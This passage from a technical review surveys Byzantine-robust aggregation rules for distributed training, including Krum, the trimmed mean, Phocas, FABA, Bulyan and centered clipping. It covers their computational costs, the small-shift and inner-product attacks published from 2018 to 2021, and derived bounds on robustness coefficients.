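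*TinyGuard* (2026) states that Krum's overhead is manageable on a network the size of LeNet, but that classical defences become computationally infeasible for models with billions of parameters. The operation counts don't support this, because computing a gradient also takes more work as the number of parameters grows. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Krum's 496 distances take about 1,500 operations per parameter, as much as training on 250 tokens, and a worker normally processes many thousands of tokens per round.

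Memory is a more serious obstacle. An averaging server can add each vector to a running total as it arrives and discard it, but a robust rule needs all n vectors together. For 32 workers and a billion parameters at four bytes each, the vectors occupy 128 gigabytes, more than many GPUs hold. Code that loads each pair separately also reads every vector 31 times. Faster code avoids this by loading a block of coordinates from all the vectors once and using it to compute part of every pairwise distance. The GPU's fast on-chip memory limits such blocks, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues could test multi-Bulyan only with fewer than 24 workers.

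More elaborate rules need even more memory if they store a full covariance matrix, which has d² entries. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) found that an older rule of this kind filled the GPU's memory as d grew, unless it processed the parameters in chunks. The paper's own rule, RandEigen, compresses the vectors first. It needed at most 0.05 GB of extra memory, and its running time grew almost in proportion to d.

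### Splitting coordinates across servers

Splitting the parameters among several servers eases both the memory and the network problem. The trimmed mean and Phocas, like the median rules, allow each server to process its own coordinates without data from the others.

Machines can compute an average by passing partial sums around, so for a gradient with d coordinates each machine sends only about 2d numbers, however many workers there are. A median cannot be computed from partial sums, but it requires no more communication than averaging if each of the n machines also acts as the server for d/n coordinates. Each machine then sends about d numbers as a worker and another d as a server. With this arrangement, the guarantees require every machine to be trustworthy as a server, even if some are Byzantine as workers.

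Rules based on distances need one more step. A squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so each server computes its own part and the servers add the parts. With 32 workers, Krum requires each server to share 496 numbers, which is negligible compared with the gradients. FABA requires only 252, but the servers must exchange them in nine stages because each removal depends on the one before. The geometric median needs an exchange after every pass. The delay comes from repeatedly waiting for these exchanges rather than from the volume of data.

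FABA can avoid the repeated waiting if the servers compute all the pairwise distances at the start. For any set of m vectors that FABA still holds,

‖vᵢ − average‖² = (1/m) · Σⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² − (1/2m²) · Σⱼ Σₖ ‖vⱼ − vₖ‖²

where j and k run over the set. One exchange then determines all nine removals, at the price of computing 496 distances instead of 252.

The difference between the two families is greater when the servers must not see the workers' data. *PRoVeFL* (2026) tested private aggregation with up to 200 participants and between two and ten servers. With 200 participants, Krum has to compare 19,900 pairs, and it became too slow for large models. The trimmed mean had acceptable overhead, clearly benefited from additional servers and required less communication than Krum.

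### The cost of discarding honest gradients

A rule that is fast per round can still slow training, because discarding honest gradients makes each update noisier. In tests by Damaskinos and colleagues, the coordinate-wise median needed no more updates than averaging when each worker used mini-batches of 250 images, but with mini-batches of 20 it never reached the same accuracy. When El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained on small pictures of clothing with 11 workers and no attackers, the median was visibly less accurate than averaging, while Multi-Krum and multi-Bulyan almost matched averaging. Larger mini-batches or more rounds can make up for the noise, but both take time.

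The number of discarded values is a poor measure of this loss. With 32 workers and b = 9, the trimmed mean averages only 14 values per coordinate. Averaging 14 values picked at random would give 2.3 times the variance of the full average. For bell-shaped noise, the trimmed mean has only about 1.2 times that variance, because the discarded values still help determine which values are in the middle.

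A slow rule can also make up for the extra time if each update is better. *Flag Aggregator* (Almasi, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) compares its rule with several others, including Phocas, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. The rule looks for a few directions that most of the gradients share, which requires a slow matrix decomposition in every round. With 15 workers, three of them sending random gradients, it took more time per round than the other rules but reached a given accuracy in a comparable time, and with longer training it reached a higher final accuracy.

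## 2018 to 2021: false gradients within the honest spread, and momentum

The early tests of Phocas and FABA relied mostly on attackers whose vectors were far longer than any honest gradient. Surviving such an attack shows only that a rule can remove obvious outliers. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers studied attackers who stay within the normal variation of honest gradients, which is easy to do because neural networks have so many parameters.

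### Honest vectors in a million dimensions

If a model has a million parameters and the honest gradients have independent noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the squared distance from an honest vector to the mean is a sum of a million terms that average σ². Every honest vector is therefore about √1,000,000 · σ = 1000σ from the mean, and these distances differ by only about 0.7σ.

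An attacker sends the mean shifted by 0.5σ in every coordinate. This vector lies √(1,000,000 · 0.25) · σ = 500σ from the mean, half as far as the honest vectors. Its individual coordinates also look ordinary, since about 31% of honest values lie farther from the mean on the same side.

Comparing vectors in pairs does not expose the false vector either. Two honest vectors lie about 1414σ apart, because their independent errors add up. The false vector is about 1118σ from each honest vector, so it is closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other.

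The noise in real gradients differs between coordinates and is partly correlated, so the lengths of honest vectors vary more than in this example. The false vector keeps its advantage as long as the noise is spread over many directions.

### How far each rule moves

If nine of 32 workers send this false vector, every rule's output moves towards it. The table gives the average shift per coordinate, calculated for bell-shaped noise.

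| Rule | Shift away from the honest mean |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.14σ |
| FABA; Multi-Krum with m = 23 | 0.20σ |
| Trimmed mean, b = 9 | 0.30σ |
| Phocas, b = 9 | 0.33σ |
| Geometric median | 0.38σ |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.41σ |
| Krum; VBOR | 0.50σ |

All the defences do worse than plain averaging. In a typical column, about seven honest values lie above the false ones. The trimmed mean drops those seven and two false values from the top, and nine honest values from the bottom. It then averages the remaining seven honest values and seven false ones.

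Phocas measures distances from this shifted centre, so it keeps all nine false values and drops nine honest ones, most of them on the side away from the attackers.

FABA starts from an average that lies about 390σ from the false vectors and 990σ from the honest ones, so it removes an honest vector nine times in a row. The attackers could go much farther, since FABA doesn't remove identical false vectors until they reach about 1.5 times the honest distance, as calculated earlier. VBOR does even worse because its cutoff of one standard deviation is about 860σ here, so it discards all 23 honest vectors and returns the false one.

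Krum selects the false vector because its score is less than half that of an honest vector. Eight of its neighbours are identical copies, but Krum would also select the false vector if only one attacker sent it. The nine false vectors all pull the geometric median in one direction, while the honest ones pull in nearly perpendicular directions and barely oppose this until the median has moved most of the way towards the false vectors.

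An attacker can also put the whole 500σ into one coordinate. The distances stay the same, so Krum again returns the false vector, now with a 500σ error in that coordinate. The coordinate-wise rules handle this case well because the false value is far from the others in its column.

None of this contradicts the convergence theorem for Krum, which here requires a gradient longer than 19,000σ. A shift of 500σ would barely change such a gradient. The same shift can reverse the update when the gradient is short compared with the noise, but the theorem does not cover that case.

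### Bulyan combines both kinds of rule

In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) showed that the error an attacker can introduce in a single coordinate under distance-based rules grows at least as fast as √d. They tested an attack on Krum, the medoid, and the exhaustive search for the most compact subset of vectors. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced Krum's accuracy by 33%, and training with the medoid gave no useful model.

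Their remedy, Bulyan, works in two steps:

1. The server applies a distance-based rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen vector into a selection, until the selection holds n − 2f vectors.
2. In each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values nearest to their median.

Bulyan's selection step excludes vectors that are far from the others overall, and its coordinate-wise step removes a large error in a single coordinate. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so the selection contains at least 2f + 3 vectors, of which at most f are false, and at least three values per coordinate remain to be averaged.

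Krum can withstand nine attackers with 21 workers, but Bulyan needs 39, the number that El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault used in their test. Bulyan selects 21 of the 39 vectors and averages only three values in each coordinate.

Bulyan defends well against a large error in one coordinate, but it is much less effective against small errors in many coordinates. Its first step uses Krum, which selects a vector shifted by 0.5σ in every coordinate, and its second step then detects nothing unusual in any single coordinate.

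### Small shifts in every coordinate

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, tested this kind of attack on real models. Their attackers did not need to see the honest workers' vectors, because when all workers draw on the same pool of data, a group of attackers can estimate the honest mean and spread from its own share.

The workers in these experiments sent updated parameters instead of gradients, which does not affect the argument. Baruch and colleagues first measured how much harm a shift does by applying it to all the workers and averaging without any defence. The table gives the best test accuracy in per cent.

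| Data set | No shift | 0.5σ | 1σ | 1.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

A shift of half a standard deviation was enough to cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than half. In the next test, attackers controlled about 20% of 51 workers and used a shift of one standard deviation. The last column is calculated from the reported losses and the attack-free accuracy of 59.6%.

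| Rule on CIFAR-10 | Relative loss of accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Krum had the same final accuracy as the undefended model did when every worker was shifted by 1σ, as expected if Krum returned a false vector in nearly every round. Even with 5% of the workers Byzantine, its accuracy fell by a third.

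Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first step can concentrate the false vectors. In the MNIST test, with 12 attackers among 51 workers, that step selects 27 vectors. If Krum picks all 12 false ones, their share rises from 24% to 44% before averaging.

The "trimmed mean" in this experiment averages the n − 2f values nearest the median, so it is closer to mean around median than to the rule that Yin and colleagues analysed. Baruch and colleagues expected all these variants to behave similarly, but they did not test Phocas or FABA.

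*A Little Is Enough* also reports backdoor attacks, which make a model give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. On MNIST, the backdoor worked on nearly every marked image under all three defences, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point. With plain averaging, it worked on 37% of marked images, and on 100% in a run with a larger shift. The conference version added the CIFAR-100 data set and reported that fewer than 25% of the workers could halve the accuracy on all three data sets.

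Plain averaging performed best against the small shifts, but an attacker who controls several workers can have one send a huge vector that ruins the average while the others send the small shifts.

One review that NeurIPS (2019) published with Baruch and colleagues' paper objected that the defences had failed outside their own assumptions. That is correct, but those assumptions rarely hold in practice. In experiments for *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020), the noise condition in Krum's theorem never held in 394 of 400 attacked training runs. The same reviewer pointed out that Baruch and colleagues had overlooked DRACO, a replication scheme that does not have to judge which vectors look normal.

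### Close to the gradient but pointing the wrong way

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, who had proposed Phocas, published their own attack a month later in *Fall of Empires* (2019). They argued that bounding the distance between a rule's output and the true gradient g is not enough. To reduce the loss, the output must also point roughly along g, so its scalar product with g must not be negative. Near a minimum, where g is short, even a small fixed error can make this product negative.

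The criticism applies to their own earlier work, because the Δ-resilience they had proved for the trimmed mean and Phocas bounds only the distance.

They illustrated the problem for Krum with nine numbers. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers send −0.1. Krum gives the attackers' value a score of 0.0244 and the best honest value a score of 0.0304, so it returns −0.1. The same numbers also defeat several other rules:

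| Rule, with f = b = 3 | Output (honest mean 0.217) |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.111 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.053 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.020 |
| Phocas, FABA, Multi-Krum with m = 6 | −0.023 |
| Krum | −0.100 |

Phocas, FABA and Multi-Krum all keep the three false values and discard the three largest honest ones, so their averages have the wrong sign. The trimmed mean and the median stay positive here, but they can fail in other cases. For example, the median of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 is 0.1, but it becomes −0.1 when two attackers send −4 and −2.

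Xie and colleagues proved a general lower bound on how far attackers can shift the coordinate-wise median when honest workers outnumber them by one. If all the false values lie on one side of the honest ones, the median is the most extreme honest value on that side, which is on average at least σ/√(n − f − 1) from the true gradient. With 12 attackers among 25 workers, this bound is 0.29σ, so the attackers can reverse the sign of any coordinate in which the gradient is smaller than that. For Gaussian noise, the expected shift is about 1.7σ.

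Their experiments tested the coordinate-wise median and Krum on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. The attack began only after training had made some progress. With 12 attackers, the median failed whenever the false vectors pointed opposite to the honest mean, and the model stopped improving even when the false vectors were all zero. With 11 attackers, Krum failed against short opposing vectors but not against long ones.

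This explains why the rules had looked better in earlier tests. The original Krum experiments used long opposing vectors, which Krum handles well. Yin and colleagues used wrong labels, which probably produce false gradients on both sides of the honest ones, so their effects on the median partly cancel. The new tests were severe, though, because nearly half the workers were Byzantine, compared with about a fifth in the tests by Baruch and colleagues.

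None of the three attack studies tested Phocas or FABA, so the results here for those two rules are calculations. The difficulty also affects later rules. In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues still attributed the wide choice of possible attacks to the high dimension and nonlinearity of neural networks, which make malicious updates hard to identify.

### Errors without any attackers

A rule based on the middle of the received vectors can also fail when every worker is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives a simple example. An odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many workers there are.

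Skewed noise causes a systematic error. One of their examples is the probability density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has a long tail of large values. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is 1.26, and adding workers does not close the gap. If the server is configured for a fifth of the workers to be Byzantine, the trimmed mean converges to 1.30, and Phocas and FABA both converge to 1.23. These two are farther from the mean than the median is, because every value they discard comes from the long tail.

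Unbalanced data can have the same effect in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues built a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before, and distributed it among 16 honest workers, each computing gradients from one image at a time. Gradients from images of the same class resemble each other, so the rules treated gradients from the rare classes as outliers. With the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum, accuracy never exceeded 75%, the combined share of the two most common classes. The trimmed mean was not limited to 75%, but this probably depends on b, since the rule approaches the median as b grows.

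Karimireddy and colleagues thought the median or Krum might be good enough for ordinary image recognition with large mini-batches, where the noise is nearly bell-shaped. They advised caution with small mini-batches, unbalanced data and language tasks.

### Why a rule needs memory

All the rules discussed so far combine the vectors of one round and then forget them. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this alone leaves a permanent error. If reordering the workers within each round does not change an algorithm's result, there is a strongly convex problem on which its final cost exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

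αV/μ

where μ is the smallest curvature of the cost function. The theorem requires enough workers for the number of rounds, but no amount of further training removes the error. The flatter the cost function, the larger the error becomes.

In the three-worker example from Dong and colleagues, described earlier, the Byzantine worker always sends w − σ, a value that honest workers also send half the time. A server can't identify the Byzantine worker from a single round, but it could if it kept a record for each worker. After 100 rounds at the same w, an honest worker's average error is typically within 0.1σ of zero, while the Byzantine worker's is still −σ.

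This works only if the same workers remain Byzantine. If the attacker can control a different set of workers in every round, the lower bound applies to all algorithms, including those with memory. Chen, Su and Xu had allowed the set to change every round, so the remedy does not work under their threat model. Karimireddy and colleagues suggested registering participants in advance to stop an attacker from returning under new identities.

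### Momentum at the workers

The server does not have to keep these records itself. Each worker can send a running average of its own gradients, called momentum, instead of its latest gradient:

mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β) · vᵢ,ₜ + β · mᵢ,ₜ₋₁

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, often 0.9. A gradient from k rounds ago has the weight (1 − β)βᵏ. If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of the average is V times the sum of the squared weights, which after many rounds gives

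variance of mᵢ = (1 − β)/(1 + β) · V

With β = 0.9 the variance falls to V/19, so the honest spread shrinks by a factor of about 4.4. In the million-parameter example, honest vectors lie about 229σ from their mean instead of 1000σ. The false vector at 500σ is now the outlier, and both FABA and Krum reject it. To stay as inconspicuous as before, the attackers must reduce their shift from 0.5σ to about 0.11σ per coordinate, or to about 0.035σ with β = 0.99.

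With a robust rule, the workers have to apply momentum before the server aggregates their vectors. Momentum at the server only smooths a result that already contains the bias, and smoothing does not remove a bias that is the same in every round. When the server simply averages the vectors, it makes no difference whether the workers or the server apply momentum.

A higher β also has a cost. Old gradients belong to earlier versions of the model, so the running average lags behind unless the model changes slowly. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore tied 1 − β to the learning rate and made both smaller for longer training. They proved that the average squared gradient norm after T rounds is then at most of the order of

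√( (V/T) · (1/n + α) )

This bound tends to zero as training continues, whereas the earlier guarantees for the trimmed mean and Phocas left a fixed error Δ. Adding workers reduces only the 1/n term. With nine attackers among 32 workers, 1/n + α is ten times 1/n, so the bound implies roughly ten times as many rounds as attack-free training, ignoring constants.

The theorem covers only rules whose expected squared error is at most a constant times α times the honest spread, so that the error disappears when there are no attackers. The median and Krum do not qualify, as the examples without attackers show. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a rule that does, called centered clipping. It starts from the previous round's result u and computes

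u + (1/n) · Σᵢ (mᵢ − u) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − u‖)

Each worker can thus move the result by at most τ/n, however long its vector is. The rule discards no workers, and one pass takes about as much computation as computing n distances. The proof is quantitatively weak because it covers at most 10% Byzantine workers and has a constant of 4,000.

The experiments went well beyond that limit. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and mini-batches of 32. They used 11 attackers for the attack from *Fall of Empires* and 5 for the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues, for flipped bits and for wrong labels. Without momentum, all the robust rules, including centered clipping, lost a lot of accuracy to the small shifts. Momentum generally helped every rule they tested. Centered clipping with momentum did best in almost all cases and often came close to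 training without attackers.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested the same idea more widely, with two attacks, six defences and 736 training configurations, each run five times. Their version of momentum omits the factor 1 − β, so it increases the variance of the vectors, but it lengthens the gradient even more. With β = 0.9 and a steady gradient, the ratio of noise to gradient again falls by a factor of 4.4.

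Where an attack had reduced the best accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum always raised it again. It recovered at least 20% in more than 60% of these cases and less in the rest. In 2022, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* gave a general convergence theorem for combining worker momentum with robust rules. Momentum averages away only noise that changes from round to round, so lasting differences between the workers' data remain. Later studies tested how much these differences matter.

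## 2021 to 2026: one measure of robustness for all the rules

By 2021 most of the rules had guarantees, but these were hard to compare. Krum's guarantee concerned the angle between its output and the gradient. The guarantees for the trimmed mean and Phocas concerned the expected distance from the gradient, and FABA's concerned the distance to the farthest honest vector. In 2022, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proposed a common scale, which divides a rule's error by the largest distance between two honest vectors. A year later, *Fixing by Mixing* introduced the robustness coefficient κ, which measures the error relative to the average spread of the honest vectors instead.

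### The robustness coefficient

A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − mean of S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖vᵢ − mean of S‖² over S)

S is the set of honest workers. The definition compares the rule's output with the mean of the honest workers' vectors, relative to the variance of those vectors, and does not involve probabilities or the true gradient.

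In the running example, the honest vectors (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 4) have squared distances of 2, 1, 1 and 8 from their mean (2, 2), so their variance is 3. With the false vector (−18, −18) added, the rules do as follows:

| Rule | Squared error | Divided by the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 32 | 10.67 |
| Krum, coordinate-wise median | 2 | 0.67 |
| Geometric median | 1.24 | 0.41 |
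| Trimmed mean | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Phocas, FABA, Multi-Krum with m = 4 | 0 | 0 |

The inequality has to hold for every S because the server doesn't know who is honest. Suppose that (−18, −18) was honest and (4, 4) was false. The honest mean is then (−3.5, −3.5) and the variance is 140.5. Phocas, FABA and Multi-Krum still return (2, 2), so their ratio is 0.43, while the trimmed mean's is 0.33. A rule's κ has to be at least as large as its worst ratio over all such cases.

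Any number above a valid κ is also valid, so two proofs can give different coefficients for the same rule. Bareilles and colleagues removed this ambiguity in 2026 by defining κ* as the smallest valid value, which is the largest ratio that any input can produce. They exclude inputs whose honest vectors are all equal, since any sensible rule returns a value shared by a majority. They also criticise the 2023 paper *Fixing by Mixing* for calling its bounds tight, but its appendix claims tightness only in order of magnitude. The constants in those bounds are far from exact.

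A larger coefficient κ allows more error to remain after training. If honest workers send exact gradients of their own cost functions, the squared gradient norm is guaranteed to be at most 4κ times the largest variance between honest gradients, plus a term that shrinks as 1/T.

### No rule can get below f/(n − 2f)

The proof uses one set of numbers that could arise in two ways. Of 20 workers, 16 send 0 and four send 1, and f is 4. If the 16 are honest, their variance is zero, so any rule with a finite κ must return 0.

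But the four workers that sent 1 may be honest, along with twelve of those that sent 0. The honest mean is then 0.25 and the variance 0.1875. The server received the same numbers, so the rule still returns 0. Its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance.

In general, the second explanation has f ones and n − 2f zeros. The mean is f/(n − f), the variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², and the ratio of the squared mean to the variance is f/(n − 2f). For small f, this ratio is roughly the fraction of Byzantine workers, and it grows without bound as that fraction approaches one half. When f is n/2 or more, both explanations can have zero variance but different means, so no finite κ exists.

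### What the published proofs give

The table lists the published bounds on κ* for n = 20 and f = 4. The Multi-Krum row is for m = n − f = 16.

| Rule | Lower bound | Upper bound | Formula for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² |
| Multi-Krum | 1.33 | 4.43 | given below |
| Geometric median | 1 | 7.11 | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 7.11 | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² |
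| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 | (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f) |

The geometric median's coefficient is the square of the constant C in the 2017 lemma of Chen, Su and Xu. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the same coefficient holds for the coordinate-wise median in each coordinate. Summing over the coordinates gives the same coefficient for whole vectors, with no factor of d. The 2022 analysis had a factor that grew with either d or n. For a large model and these 20 workers, it bounded the coordinate-wise median's error by 5 times the largest distance between honest vectors, and the κ bound lowers this to 1.9 times that distance.

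The proof for Krum defines a vector's score as its average squared distance to its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the vector itself as one of them. The squared distance between two honest vectors is, on average, twice the variance. Some honest vector therefore scores at most twice the variance, and so does the winner, which has the lowest score. At least n − 2f of the winner's neighbours are honest, which limits how far the winner can be from the honest mean. The √2 in the formula comes from the winner's distance to these neighbours, and the 1 comes from their distance to the mean. The 2023 proof combined the two distances more crudely and obtained 6 instead of (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83.

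A variant of the earlier example with workers that send +1 or −1 shows why the lower bound for Krum and the medians does not vanish as f falls. Suppose ten honest workers send −1, ten send +1, and a single Byzantine worker also sends +1. The honest mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Krum and both medians return +1, because eleven of the 21 values are +1, so the ratio is 1. The result is the same with a thousand honest workers on each side and one attacker. The attacker barely changes the average, but it gives +1 a majority, and these rules then ignore the honest workers that sent −1.

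### Multi-Krum in 2026

Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum. Bareilles and colleagues present their result as the first proof that it is robust, although the convergence proof by Damaskinos and colleagues dates from 2019. The new theorem gives a coefficient for every m up to n − f:

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · min( (√2 + 1)², (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)² )

The printed theorem has its inequality sign reversed. For small m, the first term is smaller and the bound equals Krum's. The bound starts to improve once m exceeds about 0.17n when f is a tiny fraction of n, and at m = 10 when there are 20 workers and four attackers.

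The lower bound of 4f/(n − 2f) for m = n − f comes from an example that also applies to other rules. Four honest workers send −1, twelve send 0, and four Byzantine workers send a value just under 1. The Byzantine values are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest −1s, so they get slightly lower scores, and Multi-Krum drops all four −1s. It returns 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25. The squared error is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875, so their ratio is 1.33.

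The example gives a smaller ratio when m is smaller. For m up to 12, Multi-Krum selects only zeros and the ratio is 0.33. As m grows, the upper bound falls but the lower bound from this example rises, so the theorem doesn't determine which m is best in the worst case.

The upper bound also has a defect: as f goes to zero it tends to 1. Without attackers, Multi-Krum with m = n is the plain average and has no error at all. A small change to the proof, not taken from the literature, repairs this. Each false vector that Multi-Krum selects displaces an honest one whose score is at least as high. An honest vector's score is at most the variance plus its own squared distance from the mean, so the displaced honest vectors limit how remote the selected false ones can be. Working this through for m = n − f gives

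κ* ≤ f/(n − f) · (1 + (√n + √f)/√(n − 2f))²

For n = 20 and f = 4 this is 2.06 instead of 4.43. For small f/n it approaches 4f/n, as the lower bound does.

### The trimmed mean is optimal

Bareilles and colleagues left open the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians. For the trimmed mean with b = f, a short calculation shows that κ* equals the universal lower bound f/(n − 2f). This calculation is also not from a published source.

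In each coordinate, raising a received value never lowers the trimmed mean, so attackers who want the largest upward error make all f false values enormous. The server then drops these values and the f smallest honest values, and averages the other n − 2f honest values.

Let t be the distance from that average to the honest mean. The f dropped honest values have to balance the kept ones, so on average they lie t(n − 2f)/f on the other side of the mean. The variance is smallest when all the kept values coincide and all the dropped honest ones coincide, and it is then t²(n − 2f)/f. Therefore

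t² ≤ f/(n − 2f) · variance

The same holds for downward errors, and summing over the coordinates extends the result to vectors. No rule can have a smaller κ*. With 20 workers and four attackers, the true value of κ* is 0.33, an eighth of the published bound.

The argument treats each coordinate separately, so it also covers coordinate corruption, provided the honest mean in each coordinate is taken over the values intact in that coordinate.

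The lower constant strengthens the guarantee that Dhasade and colleagues gave for their system of combined predictions, which used the 2023 value. They proved that attackers can change the predicted class only when the gap between the top two classes in the averaged prediction is less than a certain multiple of the disagreement between models. For 17 models, four of them corrupted, that multiple is 5.6 with the published κ and 2.6 with the exact one.

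They also show why a small error is not enough for this task. The averages (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.5, 0.01) are only 0.014 apart, but they predict different classes.

The calculation works for the coordinate-wise median too. When all the false values are enormous, the median is at most the average of the honest values from the middle of the list upwards. For even n there are n/2 + 1 − f of these, which leads to

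κ* = (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2)

and for odd n to (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1). These are the same expressions that Bareilles and colleagues found as lower bounds for Krum, and their example for Krum attains them for the median as well. With 20 workers and four attackers the value is 1.29. With one attacker it is still 0.90.

### A coefficient for Phocas

*Fixing by Mixing* gives no coefficient for Phocas, but most of the proof needed to derive one is in its lemma on the average of the n − f vectors nearest to an arbitrary centre. The derivation here applies that lemma with the trimmed mean as the centre, and is not a published result.

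Phocas keeps n − f values in each coordinate, so it drops one honest value for every false value it keeps. Its error is the sum of the kept false values minus the sum of the dropped honest ones, divided by n − f. Each sum contains at most f values, so the squared error is at most 2f/(n − f)² times the sum of these values' squared distances from the trimmed mean.

As in the 2018 proof, each kept false value is no farther from the trimmed mean than the honest value it displaced. The sum of squares is thus at most twice the sum over all honest values, which gives

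squared error ≤ 4f/(n − f) · (average squared distance of the honest values from the trimmed mean)

That average is the honest variance plus the squared error of the trimmed mean, so

κ of Phocas ≤ 4f/(n − f) · (1 + κ of the trimmed mean)

For n = 20 and f = 4, the published coefficient of the trimmed mean gives a bound of 3.67 for Phocas, while the exact coefficient gives 1.33. In general, the exact coefficient gives 4f/(n − 2f), which cannot be improved. In the example with four −1s, twelve 0s and four false values just under 1, the trimmed mean is 0, so Phocas keeps the false values and drops the −1s. Its ratio is then 4f/(n − 2f), the same as Multi-Krum's.

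The constant 4 in the 2018 bound for Phocas is therefore an artefact of the proof. A fair comparison must include the honest mean's distance from the true gradient, whose expected square is V/(n − f). With 20 workers and f = 6, the bound for Phocas then falls from 22.4V to 3.8V, and the bound for the trimmed mean falls from 3.06V to 1.2V. With f = 2, the bound for Phocas falls from 6.5V to 0.85V, which is less than the expected squared error of a single honest worker.

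Mean around median has the same structure, but its centre is the median. Inserting the median's exact coefficient gives at most 8f/(n − 2f + 2) for even n, or 2.29 in the example. This bound goes to zero as f does, even though the median's own coefficient doesn't, because the average of the n − f nearest values includes most of the honest values that the median ignores.

The next table combines the published bounds with these calculations for 20 workers.

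| Rule | f = 1 | f = 4 | f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean (exact) | 0.06 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Phocas (exact) | 0.22 | 1.33 | 8 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 0.22 to 0.28 | 1.33 to 2.06 | 2 to 14.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median (exact) | 0.90 | 1.29 | 3 |
| Geometric median | 0.90 to 4.46 | 1.29 to 7.11 | 3 to 36 |
| Krum | 0.90 to 6.15 | 1.29 to 7.77 | 3 to 17.5 |

Phocas's worst case is always four times as bad as the trimmed mean's. Phocas is still far better than the median when there are few attackers, but for large n the median is better once more than a quarter of the workers are Byzantine. These comparisons assume the most damaging input, which an attacker may not be able to produce.

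### The other scale: the most remote honest vector

A second group of papers divides by ε, the largest distance of an honest vector from the honest mean, instead of the average spread. A rule has constant C on this scale if

‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − honest mean‖ ≤ C · ε

In 2023, Dong and colleagues derived constants for seven rules, including Phocas and FABA. Peng and colleagues later derived constants for three rules and proved that C is at least the smaller of α/(1 − 2α) and 1. Their proof uses the same ambiguous zeros and ones as the bound on κ.

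Several details in the paper by Dong and colleagues need correcting:

- The formula for FABA bounds the squared error by an expression that the proof derives for the error itself. With 20 workers and four attackers, the proof supports C = 3.4, whereas the printed formula would give 1.8. The printed inequality happens to be true, by the sharper bound below.
- The constants for Krum and the coordinate-wise median assume that the squared distance between two honest vectors is at most 2ε². Two vectors on opposite sides of the mean can be 2ε apart, so the limit is 4ε² and both constants rise by a factor of √2.
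- The summary of constants leaves out a factor in the coordinate-wise median's that grows with either d or n.

They also describe Phocas as selecting the n − f whole vectors nearest to the trimmed mean, whereas the 2018 rule selects values separately in each coordinate. The lemma used above also applies to whole vectors, so both versions have κ at most 4f/(n − 2f). But the whole-vector version lacks dimensional Byzantine resilience, because one false value in every vector defeats it, as it does FABA.

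Except for FABA's entry, which comes from the next derivation, the third column of this table follows from the results on κ. Since the average squared distance cannot exceed ε², C is at most √κ. The figures are for a large model with n = 20 and f = 4, with the corrections applied.

| Rule | Best published C | Improved C |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.33 | |
| Trimmed mean | 0.94 | 0.58 |
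| FABA | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 10.0 | 1.13 |
| Phocas | 3.06 | 1.15 |
| Geometric median | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Krum | 4.31 | 2.79 |

Peng and colleagues give a weaker bound for the trimmed mean, 4 in this case. They bound the largest deviation in each coordinate separately and add up the results. The largest deviation in each coordinate may come from a different worker, which loosens their bound by a factor of up to √(n − f). Bounding the variance first avoids this problem, because variances add up across coordinates.

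### FABA with up to half the workers Byzantine

The best published constant for FABA, by Peng and colleagues, is 2α/(1 − 3α), which holds only for α below one third. The limit arises because their proof is based on the last honest vector that FABA removes. By then the false vectors can make up f/(n − f) of those remaining, and the proof works only if this share is below one half.

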